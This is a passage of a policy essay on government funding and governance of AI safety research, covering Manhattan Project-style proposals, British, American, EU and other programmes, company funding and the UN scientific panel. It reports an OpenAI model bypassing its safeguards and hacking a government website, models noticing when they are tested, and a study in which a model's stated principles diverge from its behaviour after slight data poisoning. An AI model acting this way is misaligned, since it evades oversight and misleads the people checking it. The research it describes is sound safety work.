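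Byrd's other figures imply a much larger increase. He thinks there were about 500 safety researchers and between 50,000 and 100,000 other AI researchers. One safety researcher for every two others would mean 25,000 to 50,000 safety researchers, or 50 to 100 times as many as there were. He settles on many thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, and compares this with the 40,500 non-construction workers on the Manhattan Project at its peak. All these numbers are rough, and the count of 500 relies on a 2022 estimate. They also leave out AI systems that can do part of the research.

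Byrd's programme has unusually broad goals. Besides alignment, it would try to make language models more reliable and to detect faked images and recordings. He wants it under international control, perhaps through the network of national AI safety institutes that several governments agreed to form in 2024. He also wants a separate public education campaign, partly to stimulate debate about the role of AI in society.

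### The call to reach general AI first

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that Congress created to advise it on relations with China, proposed a very different kind of Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the commission's call for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that it was the first of the panel's 32 recommendations. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that surpasses anything China has created.

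The Commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project national priority. It set no budget and gave little evidence that China was racing towards the same goal. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, in The Obsolete Newsletter, called its evidence "threadbare".

Hammond and the Commission took different lessons from the atomic bomb project. Hammond wanted to copy its urgency and concentration of talent so that the government could understand a dangerous technology. The Commission wanted an advantage over a rival like the one a weapon gives, which was much closer to the project's original purpose. But under both plans, the American government would work with the leading companies to build the most powerful models in the world. A Chinese official who learned of a secure site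 in the United States might struggle to tell which plan it belonged to.

| Design | Main goal | Scale | Secrecy | Who controls it | Builds powerful AI itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond's Manhattan Project | Understand and control dangerous models | Several billion dollars | High for the riskiest work | US government, with companies compelled to join | Yes, ahead of companies |
| San Francisco Project | Solve alignment | Larger than the Manhattan Project | Depends on the form | International, details open | No |
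| Sentinel | Test AI and advise regulators | Comparable to DeepMind | High security for models | Britain, later with partners | Only to keep up with the leaders |
| European CERN for AI | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | €30–35 billion over three years | Open and secure parts | Member countries | Yes |
| Goodson's AI for humanity | Open AI for everyone | Large enough to beat companies | None | International public project | Yes |
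| Byrd's crash project | Reduce many kinds of threat | Thousands of researchers or more | Not specified | International | Possibly for isolated tests |
| The Commission's programme | Reach general AI before China | Not specified | Not specified | US government, with companies under contract | Yes |

### The economic case for public money

People who want governments to pay for safety research usually argue that it is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay. Suppose some research would cost 100 and be worth 10 to each of 30 AI developers. Together they would gain 300, so the research is well worth doing. But a developer who paid for it alone would spend 100 to gain 10, so none of them does it.

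If all 30 developers shared the cost equally, each would pay about 3.3 and gain about 6.7 overall. But each would do better still by letting the other 29 pay and reading the results for free. If enough of them reason this way, the research never happens. A government can prevent this by collecting 3.3 from each developer and publishing the results.

The example also explains why companies pay for some safety research. If the same project were worth 120 to one developer, perhaps because its customers avoid unreliable products, that developer would pay for it alone. Public money is therefore most useful for work that no single company has a good reason to fund. Hammond cites interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Companies were not spending hundreds of millions of dollars on models that performed worse but were easier to understand, and most outside researchers lacked the computers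 and access to do this work.

Researchers still had much to learn. Hammond describes an OpenAI experiment that used GPT-4 to explain each of the 307,200 neurons, or small processing units, in the much older GPT-2. Only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for at least 80 per cent of their neuron's behaviour, and most of those neurons were not very interesting.

The invented example leaves out two difficulties. It assumes that developers will use the results, though nothing obliges them to. Countries, like companies, can also leave others to pay. *An International Manhattan Project for Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal on an online forum, tries to solve the second difficulty by giving only the countries and companies that contribute early access to the results. Scientists would govern the project, and the countries paying for it would have no say in choosing them. Early access would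 be a good reason to pay, but it would also keep safety methods from everyone else, and an unsafe system built by a country outside the project could harm those inside it.

### Money without a roadmap

More money may not speed up research, even when the research is worth paying for. John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas made the most careful version of this argument in 2020, when they asked how anyone could tell that general AI was close enough for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build it. They wrote about building general AI, but their reasoning also applies to making it safe.

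According to Levin and Maas, a large budget helps only when a problem has enough "surface area", meaning enough separate parts for many teams to work on at once. If the American government had spent 40 per cent of national output on nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet broken the problem down into tasks for engineers, such as separating uranium or shaping explosives. By 1942 physicists had done so, and more money could speed up the work.

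DARPA spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 on a failed attempt to build what people would now call general AI. Levin and Maas think DARPA badly misjudged how much basic science was still missing.

The proposals list several signs that a problem is ready for a crash programme. Researchers can name the remaining sub-problems, have more than one way around each likely obstacle, and get quick results from experiments. Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights, and people can estimate how much more progress a larger budget would bring.

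Parts of AI safety pass this test fairly well. Different teams can check models for dangerous abilities, protect weights from theft or study the insides of a model, and they could do more of this with more staff and computers. Work on controlling systems more capable than people passes it less well. Byrd observes that researchers cannot yet define what alignment would mean. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, adds that they may not be able to learn by trial and error, because losing control of such a system even once could be irreversible. Researchers may therefore lack quick feedback on this problem, where they need it most.

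Byrd discusses a blunter version of the objection, that ten thousand researchers would have ten thousand ideas of what AI safety is. He replies that the programme should start with a small team, including philosophers, to work out what needs doing, and then grow quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each promising approach its own team and merge the teams if one approach did clearly better than the others. These are sensible replies, but they give up part of the Manhattan Project analogy, because the result would look more like an ordinary research programme that is ready to expand. It would also conflict with the Tony Blair Institute's advice to fund a laboratory at full scale or not at all, although that advice makes sense for testing leading models, which is expensive from the start.

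Private spending on AI has risen sharply since 2020. Levin and Maas calculated that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, at 0.4 per cent of American output, would cost about $80 billion a year, and thought only a few governments could afford it. In January 2025, Microsoft alone planned to spend that much on infrastructure that year, as Petropoulos and colleagues note. Levin and Maas had also suggested that a sudden flow of money into AI laboratories would indicate that insiders could see a route to general AI. By that test, the companies found something like a roadmap for building it while safety researchers were still looking for a roadmap to make it safe. The several billion dollars that Hammond had in mind would no longer put a government ahead of the companies.

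### Effects on the research itself

A very large programme could distort a young field. Researchers tend to move towards whatever a dominant funder supports, so if officials choose the wrong approach early, better ones may lose their staff. Some groups would also relabel their existing work as safety research to qualify for the money. Hammond saw part of this danger and wanted existing alignment organisations to help set the project's priorities, or even run it. He also suggested spreading the money between competitions, short-term projects and small organisations with a single technical goal.

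The field would still be distorted if governments left it alone, because companies already draw researchers towards language models and problems that affect sales. The Tony Blair Institute wanted Sentinel to fund neglected approaches for this reason. Public money is more likely to widen the field if it comes through several funders with different judgements, which is an argument for grants over a single large laboratory.

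Safety research can also make AI more capable. Alignment researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings, which helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. A developer can use a better understanding of how models work to remove a dangerous behaviour or to make the next model more capable.

How much a programme would speed up capabilities depends on what it does. Tests for dangerous abilities and protection against theft would probably do little to speed them up. Methods that make models more obedient or reliable are harder to separate from commercial progress, though refusing to develop them would leave models less safe. Hammond's plan goes much further, because it would deliberately train models beyond the commercial frontier. Sentinel's rule against pushing capabilities ahead of safety is more cautious, but somebody would have to decide in each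 case whether safety had improved enough.

### Secrecy and racing

The most serious objection to a national project is that it could start or worsen a race between countries. Levin and Maas warned in 2020 that cooperation on AI could break down suddenly. Once governments believed that a large enough effort would produce general AI within a few years, each would worry that its rivals believed the same. Each would then have a reason to start first, even if it had no military interest in general AI and was unsure whether the science was ready.

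Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of such a race for the United States: it might lose, it might provoke a war, or the winner might lose control of what it had built. A country that feared falling behind would spend less time on alignment and be less willing to share safety research. It would also keep more of its work secret, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks.

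Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in June 2024. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely because a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that his argument depends on several optimistic assumptions. China would have to let the United States pull ahead without attacking, and then accept American terms. The American government would have to care enough about alignment to slow down when it was winning, and would have to resist using the technology against its own citizens.

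Rendall and colleagues also doubt that there is a race to win. They argue that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that the United States has loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. As they partly acknowledge, public behaviour is limited evidence of what either government is doing in secret. But if China is not racing, a programme like the Commission's could give it a reason to start. A safety project might have a similar effect. Rendall and colleagues cite Hammond's Politico essay alongside Aschenbrenner's case for keeping an American lead.

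*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares a national project with the alternatives, rating four possible futures by the danger they involve. The table shows three of them.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
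| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| International ability to halt AI, and then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements from researchers who think the current course is likely to lead to human extinction and who strongly favour the halt. The comparison between the first two rows does not depend much on that preference. A government could keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists more easily than a group of competing companies could, but the project would raise the risk of war and concentrate power, without making loss of control any less likely. The scenario assumes that the United States is trying to dominate AI worldwide, so the ratings apply much better to the Commission's plan than to the San Francisco Project or Byrd's international programme.

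Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a central project is a good idea and asks how to make one less dangerous. The proposal would give a board of technical experts legal power over major decisions. Before the project trained a new model, used it internally or gave it more access to other systems, staff would have to show that the step was safe, and a large majority of the board would have to agree. Any technical worker could stop a training run at once, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff. The project would also have internal auditors, protection for staff who dissent, and a team developing ways to check compliance with international agreements.

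One advantage of a single national project is that it could apply the same safety rules to all the leading work in the country, whereas competing companies may weaken theirs when a rival moves ahead. But this would remove only domestic competition. If the project's leaders believed that China was close behind, they would be tempted to weaken the rules too, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants them to be ready to abandon the race and turn to diplomacy.

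Her safeguards also depend almost entirely on people inside the project. The board consists of experts, and the secrecy that protects the models would make it hard for anyone else to judge whether the experts were doing their job. Hammond thought there wasn't even time for the usual public comments on new government rules. If he was right, the public would learn of the project's decisions only after it had acted on them.

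## What governments have funded, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 several governments have started paying for research on the risks of AI, but none has announced a crash programme as large as the ones essayists proposed. Most of the money has gone to institutes that test models and to fairly small grants, which is closer to what McGinnis suggested in 2010. Britain has the most extensive set of programmes.

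### Britain's institute and its first grants

In April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the idea came from a meeting where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that progress was surprising even them.

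By May 2026 the institute had £360 million in government funding and about 100 employees. Its staff look for ways to make models give dangerous help, such as instructions for producing anthrax, and report what they find to the companies. They have found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to test it. But the institute has no power to regulate, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their models. It also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so the public cannot debate those findings.

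The institute also pays outside researchers. The government announced £8.5 million for Systemic Safety Grants in May 2024, and Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the first £4 million would support about 20 projects with up to £200,000 each. The grants were for studying what happens when hospitals, banks, power companies and other organisations come to rely on AI.

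More than 300 teams applied. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose the final 20. One team planned to train trade union members to recognise the risks of AI at work. Another studied how to stop models from inferring a person's location from a photograph. This is the British programme most like the Human Genome Project's ELSI grants, though it was far smaller. A £5 million Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, mainly for research on misuse and security.

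### How the Alignment Project chooses research

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme solely for alignment research, with an initial £15 million. The first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, two British research funders, several charities, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing division. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, which helped bring the total to £27 million. The programme awarded its first grants the same day, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

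The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out how a proposal becomes a grant:

1. A university, charity or company fills in a short form. It has 500 words to describe the problem and its approach, 500 for what it will deliver and when, and 200 for the budget.
2. Reviewers judge whether the project is relevant, feasible, new and useful in practice, and whether the team can carry it out.
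3. Each team on the shortlist works for about four weeks with a "research sponsor", an adviser who helps to improve the plan.
4. A panel that does not include the sponsors assesses the full proposals. Each funder may also score them by its own criteria.
5. Successful teams sign an agreement and usually receive their money monthly, after doing the work and reporting on agreed milestones.

More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied in the first round. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, so the short initial form eliminated far more applicants than the detailed review did. A short form is an efficient way to screen many proposals, but it probably favours people who already know how to describe their work in the field's terms. The institute had invited newcomers to apply, and some winners come from other fields. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance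 AI alignment research*, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

The average grant from the £27 million would be £450,000. The Alignment Project was a large addition to a very small field, judging by what Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, spent on technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that this was about $12 million.

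This funding may not last. The government had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute later said on its *The Alignment Project* website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers will struggle to hire staff or train students for the field if they do not know whether there will be another round.

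### An early result

One of the first papers from the programme tests a method called alignment midtraining. Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text and later on examples of good behaviour, but the examples cannot cover every situation it will meet. Alignment midtraining adds a stage between these two, in which developers train the model on many documents about the principles it should follow. They hope it will apply those principles to new situations.

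In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model chooses crews for trading voyages. They trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both models to do the job on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the two conflicted.

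The model that had read about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent. The two versions of the model still discussed and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so someone who only asked about their principles would have missed the difference.

In another test, the documents covered all seven rules but the later examples covered only five. One model followed the other two rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model not trained on documents about them. For a second model, the rate rose only from 26 to 37 per cent. Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining helps when the later examples are complete and consistent, but that there is too little public evidence to rely on it for powerful systems.

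The setting was artificial, and the researchers warn that AI companies may do their midtraining differently. The research is still useful because developers can learn from it about a weakness that ordinary conversation with a model would not expose. The other projects have had less than a year, so it is too early to judge them.

### A change of course at ARIA

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research as the Pentagon's DARPA does, put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that aimed to give mathematical guarantees of safety. For example, before letting an AI system control part of an electricity grid, engineers would want a proof that its decisions would keep the voltage within safe limits, as long as their mathematical model of the grid was accurate. By April 2025 nine teams were working on such uses (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers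 awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

ARIA has since narrowed the programme to general tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of the most advanced models. The change may well be sensible, since proving that software has no serious flaw is more manageable than modelling a whole hospital or power grid. But it also supports Levin and Maas's warning about large programmes without a roadmap, because ARIA had to revise its plan within about two years, and revising a programme many times larger would have been harder.

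### The package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced about £600 million for AI, much of it in response to security scares. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. In September, news emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

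The items that CNA listed add up to £621 million:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £130 million for cyber defence
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute
- £120 million for investment in British AI companies and for research and procurement contracts
- £23 million for research on AI's economic effects
- £63 million for chip design training, regional projects and a prize

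Less than a quarter of this money is mainly for studying AI and its consequences. That share goes to the institute and to economic research. The biosecurity and cyber programmes build defences, often with AI, against dangers that AI may increase. The rest is largely industrial policy.

The £23 million for economic research is about 4 per cent of the package, close to the share that the Human Genome Project spent on ELSI. It will pay for three years of work on productivity, jobs and living standards. It does not seem to cover the legal and ethical questions that took up much of the ELSI budget.

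The Budget on 28 October raised the total further. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, put the total at more than £700 million, including over £415 million for AI security. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reported £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest American programme, the Genesis Mission, is meant to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025, and in July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for it from over 15 federal agencies. *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 challenges, among them finding the causes of chronic disease, making the electricity grid more reliable and designing parts for nuclear weapons. None of them is about the risks of AI itself.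 Like the Manhattan Project, the mission uses national laboratories and the language of national mobilisation, but it is not a version of Hammond's plan.

The Energy Department also announced the first 278 projects in July. They appear to come from a $293 million call for proposals that Liu (2026) described in April in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. The call offered small awards of $500,000 to $750,000 and large ones of $6 million to $15 million over three years. If the department kept to that budget, it made at most about 28 large awards, and the 278 projects account for only a small part of the $5 billion.

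Not all of the $5 billion adds to what the government already spends on science. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the money would come from existing agencies, including NASA and the National Science Foundation, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). The president had asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, a one-year cut almost as large as the whole Genesis Mission pledge.

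Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, learned in January 2026 that the federal programme supporting his work was ending. He then applied to the Genesis Mission and won a grant to design genomes with AI, Riddle reported in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*. Isaacs was lucky that his laboratory already used AI, because a scientist whose work did not involve it would have had little to propose.

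The cut also matters for AI safety, because the foundation is one of the few American agencies that have funded it through open competition. In 2023 it awarded $10.9 million for research on safe learning systems, through a programme it ran with Open Philanthropy. The administration has also proposed letting political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, decide which research gets federal grants. Kratsios argued that the present system no longer encourages unconventional ideas. He may be right that reviewers are cautious, but appointees could reject research that embarrassed the government or a company it favoured.

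### The American testing centre

The American counterpart of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Congress provided it with up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, which is 0.2 per cent of the sum announced for Genesis.

The centre has no permanent basis in law. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give it one and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called that amount insufficient. He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to appropriate the money separately each year. If Congress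 does not pass the bill before the new members take office in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Canada, the European Union and Singapore

Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, which opened that November. The same budget promised C$2.4 billion for AI as a whole, mostly for computing power, so safety received about 2 per cent. Part of the institute's research programme runs through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that also backs Britain's Alignment Project.

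The European Union has built its safety work around regulation. Its AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing risks such as loss of control and cyberattacks. The European AI research council that Ursula von der Leyen had promised began that November as a €107 million pilot called RAISE. Like Genesis, it is mainly about using AI in science, but it also covers research on AI itself. The AI Office has less money for studying risks than Britain's institute, but unlike the institute, it can demand information from companies and fine them.

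Singapore's government put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022, and made it the country's AI safety institute in 2024. In January 2026 the government announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030. The money is for research on responsible AI, as well as more efficient models, uses in industry and training for researchers.

### Why the totals compare poorly

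| Programme | Sum | Period | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | £360 million | Total reported in May 2026 | Testing models, research on risks |
| Addition to the institute | £120 million | Announced October 2026 | The same |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | First round, 2025–26 | Alignment research |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Programme launched in 2024 | Mathematical assurance |
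| American testing centre | Up to $10 million | One year | Testing and standards |
| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion | Not specified | Using AI in science |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Research on risks |
| EU AI Office contracts | About €9 million | Tender of 2025 | Assessing risks for regulators |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | From 2022 | Trustworthy technology, later AI safety |

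These figures measure different things, so adding them up or ranking the countries by them would be misleading. The New York Times compares Britain's £360 million, or about $480 million, with the American centre's $10 million, but the British figure covers several years and the American figure covers one. If Britain spread its money over five years, it would spend about $96 million a year. That is still more than nine times the American figure, compared with 48 times before the adjustment.

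Adding up the British programmes would also count some money twice, because ARIA and the main research council are among the backers of the Alignment Project. Some totals include computing credits as well as cash. Broad labels cause the largest errors. Britain's main research council has a four-year, £1.6 billion AI plan, according to DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*. That figure shows that Britain spends heavily on AI research, but someone could wrongly cite it as evidence of heavy spending on AI safety.

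The ELSI programme is a more useful comparison because its funding was a share of a budget. If the Genesis Mission followed the NIH's 5 per cent rule, it would spend $250 million of its $5 billion on studying the consequences of AI, or 25 times the testing centre's annual budget. But much of the $5 billion consists of data, facilities and funding that agencies already had. The same share of the $293 million call for proposals alone would be less than $15 million. Any proposal for an ELSI-style share for AI therefore needs to specify which funds the percentage applies to.

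### Company money and company models

OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are also contributing. All four companies develop or sell the systems the research is supposed to make safe, which raises the same worry about independence as ELSI did.

A company could influence the research directly if it helped to choose the projects. OpenAI denies doing this in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, saying its grant only increased the number of projects that the fund could support from a list that experts had already reviewed. This is plausible for the first round, because OpenAI joined after the applications were in. But the programme's rules let every funder score proposals by its own criteria, and Anthropic and Amazon were members from the start. Zico Kolter, one of the programme's advisers, also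 sits on OpenAI's board. This doesn't show that a company blocked a project, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if one had.

Funders could also influence research indirectly, because researchers who hope for another grant may avoid questions the funders would dislike, such as whether companies follow their own safety policies or whether those companies should build more capable systems at all. Companies have good reason to pay for alignment research, which is useful to them, but less reason to pay for research that might support strict regulation.

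The main argument for working with the companies is that outside researchers need their models and computing power. Nobody can test the safeguards of an unreleased model without access to it, and large experiments need more computing power than most universities can afford. Amazon offered the Alignment Project's researchers up to £5 million in computing credits for this reason. Refusing all help from companies would leave the most important experiments to the companies' own staff, whose independence is even more doubtful.

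This is a strong argument for accepting access and computing power, but a weaker one for accepting cash. OpenAI says that companies are best placed to do research that depends on leading models, while independent teams are valuable for theory and unconventional ideas. Those teams mostly need salaries, which a government can pay. OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than 5 per cent of the extra money that the British government allocated to its institute in October 2026. The government could have paid that amount itself and removed one source of doubt.

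With its new biosecurity laboratory, Britain is becoming more dependent on AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is spending on the laboratory, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Supplying the credits presumably costs the companies much less. The conflict of interest is smaller than it would be at the AI Security Institute, because the laboratory's job is to detect biological threats, not to judge its suppliers. But a government that has built an important service on two companies' models may hesitate to restrict those models.

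Hogarth dealt with his own conflict of interest by selling his stake in Anthropic after he joined the taskforce. The British institute has a conflict it cannot remove by selling shares, because it needs companies' permission to test their unreleased models. A company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. A legal right to inspect models would solve this problem better than any rule about donations.

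The midtraining paper gives some support to both sides. It was funded partly by AI companies, through a fund they pay into, and still reached an awkward conclusion about a method that interests them. But the companies did not give Baines and colleagues the information they most needed, so the researchers had to experiment on models that anyone can download and rely on public descriptions of how midtraining works.

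## The United Nations panel and the global dialogue, 2023 to 2026

Most governments have no institute that can test advanced AI, so they rely on others' accounts of what it can do. In 2023, politicians and technology executives began proposing a scientific assessment that all governments could share, usually modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

### The climate panel as a model

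Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988 to write scientific assessments. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes how a report comes about:

1. Experts draft an outline, and the member governments approve it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the scientists who lead the IPCC choose among them.
3. Outside experts comment on a first draft, then experts and governments comment on a second. The IPCC publishes every comment with the authors' reply.
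4. Governments go through the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the authors present, until they agree on the text. They accept the much longer full report as a whole.

The authors attend the last stage to ensure that no change contradicts the full report, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). The procedure is slow, but governments cannot easily dismiss a summary after agreeing to every sentence in it.

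It also gives governments several chances to influence the science. *Politics of approval*, a scholarly chapter on the final stage, notes that governments can shape a report before then through the outline and the choice of authors. They often receive the final draft of the summary only a day, or even an hour, before the approval meeting opens. A cycle of reports takes six or seven years. In 2025 governments again failed to agree on a timetable for the next one (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Some wanted the reports ready for a 2028 review of the Paris climate agreement, and others wanted more time to read them.

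European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for a similar panel on AI in September 2023 (ANSA, 2023). A month later, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and former Google head Eric Schmidt made the same case. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) proposed that computer scientists and other researchers run the body, not diplomats or political appointees. It would report what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving and what risks they posed, and would leave policy to others.

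This plan copied the scientists' role in the IPCC but left out the governments' role. Another difference from the IPCC is that climate scientists publish their data, while AI companies keep much of theirs private. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, by Suleyman, Cuéllar, Schmidt, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and three others (2023), proposed that the new body protect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel comfortable sharing details. That might have produced better-informed reports, but outsiders could not have checked the confidential parts.

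### The International AI Safety Report

Britain acted first, at the end of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that like-minded governments had agreed to set up an international advisory panel inspired by the IPCC. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, opposed the idea in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, which called the IPCC's own reports "supposedly authoritative".

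The British government commissioned the report and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, to chair it. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, appeared in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the text. Governments do not approve it, which makes the report much faster to produce than an IPCC assessment, but no government has committed itself to the findings.

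The second edition, published in February 2026, focuses more narrowly than the first on new risks from the most capable general-purpose systems, and gives less space to older problems such as biased decisions. It adds scenarios and forecasts for the years to 2030. It also presents new evidence that models can often tell when someone is testing them, which makes good test results harder to trust. Because AI was changing so quickly, Bengio's team published two short updates between the editions. The United States supported the first edition but not the second.

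### Resolution 79/325

The UN's own panel began with an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in October 2023. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel and a separate policy dialogue, and governments accepted both in principle that month. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325 and adopted without a vote, created the panel and the dialogue.

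The resolution gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Anyone could apply through an open call. The Secretary-General proposes a list, taking account of expertise, region and gender, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. The panel must publish one report a year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and may also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. Military uses of AI are outside its remit.

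The most disputed point was how much say governments should have. Oweke recounts in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted some channel for guiding the panel's administration, while richer countries fiercely opposed any. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so this is one side's account. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could add dissenting footnotes and change the wording of the annual report by a two-thirds vote. The final resolution contains no such arrangement.

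| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up by | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Britain, after the 2023 summit | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Final say over the text | Authors, with governments approving the summary | The chair | The 40 members |
| Subject | Climate change, its effects and possible responses | Risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |
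| Usual interval | Six to seven years | About a year | One year |

### The United States and China

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that two UN technology bodies and UNESCO, the UN's science and culture body, reviewed the candidates. The Assembly appointed his 40 nominees in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

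The United States had changed course since March 2024, when the Assembly unanimously passed an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The American delegate at the February vote, Lauren Lovelace, said her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. She also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, Inquirer Plus reported.

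The first objection does not fit this panel well, because the panel cannot make rules, inspect companies or even recommend a policy. The second is more reasonable. The UN published its criteria, but outsiders can hardly tell why these 40 people were chosen over the other 2,560. American opposition matters more than a single vote normally would, because the companies with the most important unpublished evidence are mostly American.

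China voted for the panel and says the UN should be the main forum for governing AI. It also sponsored a 2024 resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, based in Shanghai. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University, welcomed the panel's first report and drew attention to its passages on developing countries and on Chinese models that anyone can download. China has an obvious interest in a forum where developing countries hold most of the votes and nobody discusses military AI. Its support may still be sincere, but the panel has not yet published anything that China would find hard to accept.

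### Who sits on the panel

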